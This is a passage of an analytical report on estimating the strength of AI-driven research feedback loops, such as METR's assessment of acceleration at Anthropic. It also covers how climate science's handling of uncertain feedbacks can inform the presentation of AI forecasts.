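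The three terms also have to be consistent with each other. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year, an effect of 6.5 would imply a gain of about 25 ECI points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. A threefold gain in efficiency implies about 17 points a year, which is closer. The tenfold figure should probably be paired with a smaller effect of efficiency on capability. Halving that effect puts the requirement back at 15 per cent.

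### Naam's estimate

Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Labour's limited share of research effort could explain the difference. If labour supplies one third of effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, making staff four times as productive raises effort by only 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, the loop would have to be about 11 times stronger. Naam did not derive his range this way, but the calculation shows that it doesn't require unusual assumptions.

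Naam's main evidence is that models perform worse on real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI published how often its models completed its own research tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded only 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that their time horizon for this work, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time, is about 15 minutes. Extending benchmark results gave a time horizon of about 4 hours, 16 times as long, for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same summer.

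The gap partly reflects the success rate he chose. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, so the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was probably around two hours in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

AI could also speed up research a lot even if it can work unaided only for short periods, because researchers can correct an agent and let it continue. Naam's data are good evidence that AI can't yet run research alone, but weaker evidence about how much it helps human researchers. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay after a long private debate with him, remains agnostic and notes that the argument rests on many assumptions.

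### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

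METR measured how fast scores rose on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It compared the period since October 2025 with the period before.

| Analysis | Recent growth in scores, against the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
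| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |

METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, applies only to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The scores could be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

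The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of the 80 per cent figure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This fits nostalgebraist's explanation for part of the speed-up at Anthropic.

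Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR itself as too sensitive. Much of the redacted evidence that METR did see had several plausible interpretations.

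METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### From a faster pace to the strength of the loop

A doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop has crossed the threshold. In the three-term model, if outside inputs grow steadily and growth rates have settled, then:

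pace of capability gains = pace without AI's help / (1 − strength of the loop)

This has the same form as the climate formula for warming. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace of progress and then keeps it there. If outside inputs stopped growing, progress would slow. The pace rises without limit only if the strength reaches 1.

The formula puts the three estimates on one scale.

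| Evidence | Pace, against no help from AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.1–1.25 times | 0.1–0.2 |
| METR, if AI caused 80% of a doubling | 1.7 times | 0.43 |
| METR, if AI caused all of a doubling | 2 times | 0.50 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.3 times | 0.56 |
| METR, if AI caused all of a threefold speed-up | 3 times | 0.67 |

The calibration and METR's estimate are close, although one uses a staff survey and the other mainly uses benchmark scores. Both rely on Anthropic, so they could share errors. The two estimates also make Naam's range look too low for Anthropic in late 2026, unless METR has greatly overestimated AI's contribution.

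The formula is least reliable when the pace is changing, as it is now. Growth takes years to settle, so a doubling within one year could mean the loop is stronger than 0.5. But a one-off change, such as staff starting to use agents that already existed, can temporarily raise the pace even if the loop is weak. A few more years of data at a steady pace would distinguish these cases, but the loop could cross the threshold in the meantime.

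Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed this threshold already. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. A doubling is a sensible trigger for precautions because risks arrive sooner at twice the pace, but a company could reach it with a feedback loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

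### What companies publish about research automation

The calibration requires knowing how much a company's total research effort changes when capability rises by one point and everything else stays the same, but companies mostly publish other data.

The most dramatic figures are self-reports of productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

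Even accurate answers would describe the productivity of individual staff rather than overall research effort. If labour supplies a third of research effort, a 12-fold gain in productivity raises effort 2.3-fold, and the doubling of productivity since Mythos 5 raises it by 26 per cent. For the effect on research effort to exceed 15 per cent per ECI point, the newer model could be at most 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Claude's score has risen by about a point a month on average, so the gap was probably larger.

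Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also publishes how much Claude contributes to its research tasks. According to Naam, its figures show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completing none of them by itself. How much this speeds up research depends on how much time Claude saves on those tasks. If Claude saved staff a tenth of their time on 90 per cent of the work, they could do about 10 per cent more research. If it saved them half their time, they could do about 80 per cent more. Either gain would be smaller if researchers had to wait for compute.

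OpenAI's task data show that AI helps more with some research tasks than with others. In the November update, agents working alone succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run models.

Another OpenAI figure is closer to what the calibration needs. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If compute supplies two thirds of research effort and labour one third, these losses would cut effort by 21 and 16 per cent. This implies that the agents raise effort by roughly 20 to 27 per cent, which is much less than the productivity surveys suggest but still relies on researchers' opinions. To get the effect per ECI point, OpenAI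 would have to repeat the question for agents of different capability.

According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. This classification is useful for deciding on safeguards, but it doesn't provide a speed-up that a forecaster could put into the equation.

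### Which disclosures would help

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could collect and share. The table matches some of their requests to the three terms.

| Term | Evidence available now | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Rough growth rates of efficiency, staff and chips | Training compute of models since 2024; yearly research spending on staff, experiments and running AI |
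| Effect of capability on research effort | Surveys, code counts and task ratings | Randomised trials that give researchers AI of different capability |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | ECI scores and training compute | Efficiency gains at several scales of training |

Spending on running AI for research may be the most useful single figure, because it gives another way to estimate the middle term. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying AI's share of research spending by the value of one ECI point, measured as the percentage increase in copies of the same model that would be equally useful. Older estimates imply a value of 15 to 30 per cent, so running AI would have to account for between half and all of research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold.

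No company publishes this share. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably below list price, and compute for experiments is expensive too, but AI's share is clearly no longer negligible. The method also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, which is doubtful when AI use is growing this fast.

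Experiments would avoid that assumption but are becoming harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes problems with trials that time developers with and without AI. Which tasks end up in the study depends partly on how much developers expect AI to help. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures their output.

A trial inside a company could instead assign whole teams to a stronger or a weaker model and compare their research progress. Suppose the output of similar teams typically varies by about 50 per cent. If the models were one ECI point apart, a standard trial would need about 870 teams in each group to distinguish an effect of 15 per cent per point from one of 9 per cent. If they were five points apart, it would need about 35 teams in each group.

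Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show whether compute limits what extra AI labour can achieve. Outside researchers can measure some of this too. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results came from a single run on one problem, so companies would need to repeat the comparison on their own research.

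## What can AI forecasters borrow from climate science's treatment of feedback uncertainty?

AI forecasters can borrow most of the methods that climate scientists use to report uncertain feedbacks, but they shouldn't expect their ranges to be as narrow. Climate scientists can test their estimates against past climates, and AI research has no counterpart to these.

### Reporting the uncertain quantity itself

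Climate scientists have published a range for equilibrium climate sensitivity since 1979, when a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C without saying how likely the true value was to lie in that range. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range but called it "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The chance that the true value lay outside the range could therefore be as high as one in three. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

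That assessment drew heavily on *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020). They combined evidence from individual feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, from recent warming, and from climates of the distant past. For each line of evidence, they calculated how probable that evidence would be at every possible value of climate sensitivity, and then multiplied the results. They found values below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of the three lines. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C was how much the planet cooled in the last ice age.

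They used a single definition of sensitivity throughout, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Earlier studies had used different or vague definitions, which made some estimates appear to conflict when they did not. They also repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Calculation | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
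| Without the evidence on individual feedbacks | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Extreme errors more likely | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–4.9 °C |
| Different starting assumption | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Different starting assumption, without the evidence on individual feedbacks | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

The starting assumption is what the researchers believe before they consider the evidence. In the main calculation, they assumed that every value of the total feedback was equally likely, and in the alternative they assumed this about every value of the sensitivity instead.

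AI forecasters face the same choice. Suppose efficiency triples each year at the start, and a forecaster knows only that the formula for fully automated research will diverge in 5 to 50 years. If every date in that range is equally likely, the median is 27.5 years. If every value of p that gives such a date is equally likely, the median is about 9 years. AI forecasters lack the evidence that makes this choice fairly unimportant in climate science.

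AI forecasters could easily follow climate scientists in reporting a range for the uncertain quantity itself, either the returns to research, r, or the strength of the whole feedback loop. They usually publish dates, which also depend on assumptions about chips, spending and how difficult the target is to reach. A range would let readers compare the feedback assumptions directly. Forecasters would have to state which r they mean, since Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall by two thirds once they adjust for fixed compute.

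### When several lines of evidence narrow a range

Combining lines of evidence narrows a range substantially only if their errors are largely independent. Similarly, averaging forecasts helps little when they share inputs. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of this kind of reasoning, reports that researchers keep the original bounds on climate sensitivity if independent evidence doesn't meet the conditions for narrowing them.

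Most evidence on AI feedback does not meet this standard. Several estimates of r use Epoch AI's data on algorithmic progress, and the best recent measurements come from Anthropic. Sherwood and colleagues test how their results change when they leave out a whole line of evidence. AI forecasters could do the same, for example by reporting how far their forecast dates would move without any data from Anthropic.

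Conflicting evidence can also make a range too narrow, which Marvel and Webb (2025) call the "Twin Peaks" problem in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. If two lines of evidence disagree, few values are compatible with both, so multiplying their likelihoods gives a narrower range as the disagreement grows.

Suppose a forecaster combines Naam's estimate of the software loop's strength, about 0.15, with the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, and gives each a standard error of 0.1. Multiplying the two distributions gives 0.36 with a standard error of 0.07. This seems more precise than either estimate, but it is about two of the original standard errors away from both.

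A better explanation may be that the two estimates measure different things, since one relies mainly on OpenAI's task data and the other on a survey of Anthropic's staff. Marvel and Webb recommend a statistical method that allows for such differences. When they applied it to published estimates of how much the planet cooled in the last ice age, the 90 per cent range was 4.8 to 5.9 °C. Assuming that every study measured the same thing gave a narrower range of 4.5 to 4.8 °C.

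Sherwood and colleagues also use "storylines", which set out everything that would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very high or very low. AI forecasters can do the same even when the data are too poor for a formal calculation. For example, if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a loop strength of 0.2 would mean AI caused only about a third of the acceleration, on a logarithmic scale, whereas METR guesses 80 per cent. Readers can then judge whether METR could be wrong by that much.

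### Separating likelihood from confidence

The IPCC's 2010 guidance note for its authors defines two scales. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to ordinary words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

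The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far studies and experts agree. In the sixth assessment, for example, the IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper bound on climate sensitivity, largely because, as Marvel and Webb explain, the lines of evidence didn't all support the same upper bound.

AI forecasters could adopt the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales now. Tadepalli found that software progress accelerates in 49 per cent of draws, but warned against treating this as a precise probability. A forecaster who agreed with the model might call acceleration "about as likely as not (low confidence)". Readers would then know that the next good measurement could change the probability a great deal.

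The AI Futures Project's November revision shows why the distinction matters. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the speed-up that the group later inferred from METR's report had a less than 4 per cent chance of happening, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. With a low confidence rating attached, readers would have known that the figure came from a model whose feedback assumptions nobody had been able to test.

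A well-constructed probability includes all the forecaster's doubts that matter for a single bet. But a person deciding whether to wait for more evidence also needs to know how much the probability might change, and 49 per cent alone doesn't show this.

Deciding who would assign the ratings is harder. The IPCC uses large teams of authors and several rounds of outside review, while AI forecasters would mostly rate their own work. Agreement among them is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

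### Splitting uncertainty by source and lead time

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the uncertainty in temperature projections among natural variability, differences between climate models, and future emissions. Natural variability matters most in the first years. For global temperature, emissions become the main source of uncertainty by the end of the century.

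Results from Sherwood and colleagues show how much emissions matter by then. The table gives warming relative to 1985–2005 under four standard scenarios, which range from strong cuts in emissions (RCP2.6) to very high emissions (RCP8.5).

| Scenario | Median warming by late this century | 66% range | Chance of passing about 2 °C above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 1.0 °C | 0.7–1.4 °C | 17% |
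| RCP4.5 | 1.8 °C | 1.4–2.3 °C | 83% |
| RCP6.0 | 2.0 °C | 1.6–2.6 °C | 92% |
| RCP8.5 | 3.5 °C | 3.0–4.2 °C | More than 99% |

Median late-century warming differs by 2.5 °C between the lowest and highest scenarios, while the 66 per cent range within each scenario is at most 1.2 °C wide. Even perfect knowledge of the climate would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about warming unresolved.

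A similar calculation is possible for the growth of algorithmic efficiency once AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. The next table uses the leading terms of the earlier formula, with three illustrative assumptions:

- The starting growth rate is 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so efficiency initially grows about 2.2-fold to 4.1-fold a year.
- The feedback parameter p has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1.
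- There is a 50 per cent chance that governments or companies halve the pace of progress after the second year.

| Length of forecast | Variance from the starting pace | From the feedback | From the possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 years | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 years | 43% | 44% | 13% |

Almost all the benefit of better data for a one-year forecast comes from measuring how fast efficiency is growing, but measuring the feedback helps just as much when the forecast covers five years. A single ranking of the important parameters would hide this difference, so forecasters should publish a separate ranking for each lead time.

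This practice carries over well, except that the sources of uncertainty in AI forecasts may be correlated. In the table, the slowdown is equally likely whether p is high or low, but governments may be more likely to intervene if progress accelerates sharply. If so, the variance could not be divided cleanly between the sources.

### Keeping human choices in scenarios

Sherwood and colleagues give probabilities for warming within each scenario but not for the scenarios themselves. The IPCC had also published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, which led to a dispute.

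The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and that users will make their own guesses if experts provide none. Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which don't exist for societies' future choices. They worried that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge.

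Later experience partly supports Schneider, because RCP8.5 was published without a probability and readers supplied one. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, criticised the scenario's widespread use as a forecast of what would happen without new climate policy. Sherwood and colleagues cite them and agree that it is better to treat RCP8.5 as a worst case. Using it as a forecast is a large mistake, since median warming is 3.5 °C under RCP8.5 but only 1.8 °C under RCP4.5.

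Readers could similarly mistake conditional AI scenarios for unconditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project's November dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It would help if several forecasting groups ran their models on the same few scenarios, such as continued growth in compute, a cap on compute, and a negotiated slowdown. Differences between their results would then come from the models rather than from unstated assumptions about policy.

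Such scenarios should contain only things that people can choose. Sarma and colleagues report that an earlier RAND paper, Chessen and Chowdhury (2025), proposed comparing AI futures along dimensions that include centralised ownership, the role of governance, and takeoff speed. People can largely choose ownership and governance, but takeoff speed depends partly on r, so fixing takeoff speed in a scenario would hide uncertainty that the forecast should report.

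Schneider's argument still matters for anyone affected by decisions they don't control. A coastal city can't set the world's emissions, and a country without a leading AI company can't decide whether the companies slow down. Both have to plan for what others will probably do. Forecasters can help them by publishing the results for each scenario first and the probabilities of the scenarios separately, so that readers who disagree with the probabilities can substitute their own.

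### Weighting models by how well they fit the evidence

Newer climate models disagree more about climate sensitivity than older ones did. Their range widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next, even as the IPCC narrowed its own estimate. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) warned in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* that some of the newer models warm too fast, so a simple average of all of them would exaggerate future warming. The IPCC had avoided this by using other evidence, including observed warming, to constrain its global temperature projections.

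Marvel and Webb recommend a general rule for such cases:

new weight of a model ∝ earlier weight × probability the model gave to the evidence

Even when feedback models can be tested against data, the choice of data can change which model comes out ahead. One comparison used two models of the last ice age, one in which the strength of feedback is constant and one in which it changes with temperature. With one set of temperature and heating estimates, the evidence favours changing feedback by 1.33 to 1. With another, the ratio is 0.93 to 1, which slightly favours constant feedback. If the two models start with equal weights, the changing-feedback model gets a weight of 57 per cent in the first case and 48 per cent in the second.

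AI forecasters already do something similar. The AI Futures Project updated its dates by discarding model runs that didn't match the estimated speed-up. But models with very different long-term forecasts can fit early data equally well. The table below compares the formula at p = −0.1 and p = +0.1 when efficiency initially triples each year. It assumes that total growth exactly matches the faster model's prediction, and that researchers can measure it with a standard error of a factor of 1.5.

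| Time since AI took over research | Growth at p = −0.1 | Growth at p = +0.1 | Evidence for the faster model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.05 to 1 |
| 2 years | 7.3-fold | 12-fold | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 years | 17-fold | 55-fold | 56 to 1 |

After one year, the data are almost no help in choosing between the models. They become decisive in the third year, but by then efficiency is 55 times its starting level and it is too late for most preparations.

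Weighting individual forecasters is more practical in the short term. Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. In an experiment they describe from 2021 to 2023, forecasts informed by machine-learning expertise and those from the prediction platform Metaculus did best on AI benchmarks. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. But they caution that success on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones, and they consider extending these weights to long-range forecasts an open problem.

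### Proposals to copy climate science

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to the early days of climate projection, when the stakes were high but scientists had little feedback on how accurate their projections were. They want independent researchers to examine influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as climate models are examined. They recommend that outside teams replicate the models, test how sensitive the results are to each parameter, and build competing models with different structures.

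They also call for a public record of the assumptions in each major forecasting model. This is probably the easiest of their proposals to carry out, and it would make most of the others easier. Without one, an outsider comparing r across the models discussed here would first have to work out which inputs count as research effort in each model.

Sarma and colleagues' proposals on scenarios come more from defence planning than from climate science. Military planners prepare for events that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, and they do so without first agreeing on how likely those events are. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasts to support similar preparation, and to show how the outcome would change under different policies.

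The RAND report synthesizes existing work and contains no new measurements. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of human researchers, who checked it. The report's recommendations therefore rest on the arguments for them, and nobody has yet shown that climate-style review makes AI forecasts more accurate.

### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists know fairly precisely how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet without feedback, but AI forecasters have no such baseline for AI progress. Anthropic's recent progress appears twice as fast as in the earlier period METR compared it with, although that period may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25 per cent higher than in that period, the speed-up is only 1.6-fold. Even if AI caused all of it, the estimated strength of the feedback loop would fall from 0.50 to 0.38.

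Climate scientists can also test their estimates against climates very different from today's. RealClimate describes an earlier study that combined twentieth-century observations with data from the last ice age, which constrained climate sensitivity much better than either source alone. Past climates can also give reason to keep the range wide, since the extreme warmth of the Eocene, about 50 million years ago, makes very high sensitivities harder to dismiss. AI forecasters have no comparable test, because there has been no earlier period in which machines did most of the research. The lack of one matters more for AI because r may lie on either side of its threshold, whereas climate scientists can rule out an unstable climate.

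The strength of feedback can change in both climate and AI development. Marvel and Webb give an example in which 5 °C of cooling changes the climate feedback by 0.5 watts per square metre per degree, when the central estimate of its size today is about 1.3. That is a large change, but scientists can look for signs of it in the ice-age record. Going from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them could change r by more, and there will be no record of that change until it happens.

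Published forecasts can also alter what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the whole industry. A climate projection can change emissions but not how strongly clouds respond to warming. Similarly, an AI forecast probably affects investment and regulation much more than r. That is another reason to put investment and regulation into scenarios and report r separately.

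The IPCC's schedule would be too slow for AI. Eight years passed between its 2013 and 2021 assessments of climate sensitivity. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI capabilities were advancing quickly.

These differences are reasons to report wider ranges, but most of them don't undermine the methods themselves. Sherwood and colleagues accounted for doubts about their own method by publishing a second range alongside their main 66 per cent range. The main range is 1.3 °C wide, and the second, 2.3 to 4.5 °C, is about 70 per cent wider because it covers the results of other plausible assumptions. An AI forecaster could likewise publish one range from the preferred model and another that covers different data, equations and starting assumptions.

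In AI forecasting, however, widening a range can itself raise the estimated risk. In the earlier example, where p has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula has about a 3 per cent chance of diverging within five years. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 18 per cent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. A forecaster who widens the range should therefore explain how much of the added risk comes from ignorance about p.

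## How should forecasts with uncertain feedback be presented?

Forecasters should publish the whole spread of results and the feedback values that produce each part of it. A single number or story leaves out too much, as the earlier five-year example shows. In that example, efficiency is tripling each year when fully automated research begins, and the feedback parameter p has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1.

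### One forecast in four formats

The median forecast is that efficiency grows 243-fold in five years. Presented alone, this number shows none of the uncertainty about feedback, because someone who was certain that p is zero would publish the same number.

The mean is no better, because the 3.4 per cent of cases that diverge within five years make it infinite. Deleting those cases doesn't help, because growth in the cases just below the threshold is finite but so large that the mean is still infinite. A simulation would still print an average, but it would depend almost entirely on the one draw closest to the threshold, so a second run could give a very different answer.

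As a range, the forecast depends on how many cases the forecaster decides to cover.

| Cases covered | Growth in efficiency after five years |
|---|---|
| Middle half | 107-fold to 955-fold |
| Middle two-thirds | 80-fold to 2,900-fold |
| Middle 80% | 64-fold to 13,000-fold |
| Middle 90% | 50-fold to 1.5 million-fold |
| Middle 95% | 42-fold to no upper limit |

The lower end hardly changes, but the upper end rises from under a thousand to infinity. A forecaster who publishes only one of these ranges also chooses how alarming the forecast looks. The range also doesn't show why the results differ.

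A table by value of p does show this:

| Value of p | Chance | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.1 | 16% | Less than 80-fold |
| −0.1 to 0 | 34% | 80-fold to 243-fold |
| 0 to 0.1 | 34% | 243-fold to 2,900-fold |
| 0.1 to 0.18 | 12% | More than 2,900-fold |
| Above 0.18 | 3% | The formula has diverged |

Readers who disagree with the chances can substitute their own. But the table does not show the assumptions that every row shares. If efficiency initially grew 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, growth at p = 0 would be 98-fold rather than 243-fold.

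The forecast could be presented as three scenarios. In the first, research gets harder, and by the end of the fifth year efficiency doubles only once a year (p = −0.1). In the second, efficiency keeps doubling every seven and a half months (p = 0). In the third, it doubles every three and a half months by the end of the fifth year (p = +0.1). Scenarios are easier to picture than a value of p, but these don't include probabilities, and many readers will assume that the middle one is the prediction. They also leave out the one-third of cases in which p lies outside this range, including every case that diverges.

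Forecasters can avoid the infinite mean by estimating when efficiency will reach a fixed level, which is a good reason to publish dates. Efficiency reaches 243 times its starting value after 3.8 years at p = +0.1 and after 6.7 years at p = −0.1, and the mean time across all cases is about 5.3 years. But dates can make the difference between cases seem modest. These two are only about three years apart, yet they differ 36-fold in how far efficiency has risen by year five.

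Dates can also mislead if the event may never happen. The formula diverges in half of the cases, and the median date among those is 13.5 years away. A headline of "13.5 years" would be accurate only if it included the condition that the formula diverges.

### Stories, ranges and medians in published forecasts

*AI 2027* presents its forecast as one detailed story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its authors suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures are slower. The most likely single year was 2027, but the authors' medians were later. The two can differ because the possible dates have a long tail towards later years.

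Critics object that readers take the scenario as the group's central forecast. The accompanying summary encouraged this reading by describing the scenario as the authors' "best guess". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project added a clarification to the announcement of its newer model, explaining how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*.

Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance.

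A detailed scenario is still useful for testing plans. Marsh observes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great until someone traces their effects through a scenario. A scenario used this way has to be plausible and specific, but it doesn't have to be the most likely future.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* instead gives a range, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. This avoids false precision, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong, and it is hard to act on without knowing which outcomes are more likely. Scenario sets such as the OECD's have the same limitation if they come without probabilities. They are more useful when they include the cause of each scenario, because a plateau caused by weak feedback calls for different preparation from one caused by a fall in investment.

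Surveys usually report medians, which depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wording for the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Some medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, reports experts' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) assuming it arrives within a stated period. Anyone who quotes such a date should also give the probability that the condition holds.

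### What better presentation cannot fix

Sarma and colleagues identify four gaps in AGI forecasting:

- Too few forecasts have reached their resolution dates for anyone to check how well calibrated the forecasters are.
- Benchmarks saturate, often within two years of release, and developers can tune their models to them.
- Outsiders have no continuous view of what the newest models can do.
- Independent researchers have not validated the most influential forecasting models.

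Even filling the first gap would only partly help with forecasts that depend on feedback, because a good record from years when feedback was weak is little evidence of accuracy when feedback is strong.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a government told that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. In the five-year example, suppose a policy halves the pace of progress after the second year. At p = −0.1, this reduces five-year growth from 80-fold to 26-fold, a factor of about 3. At p = +0.1, it reduces growth from 2,900-fold to about 130-fold, a factor of more than 20. The same policy reduces growth by a larger factor when feedback is stronger, and none of the four formats above would show this.

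### Does a formal model give guesses too much authority?

An online discussion of Forethought's 2025 paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion became a dispute about false precision. One reader complained that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. For example, the paper estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it.

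The reader also pointed out that half the inputs to one important estimate of how much automating research would speed up progress were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Most people would never read closely enough to learn this, and would assume that a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation contained strong evidence.

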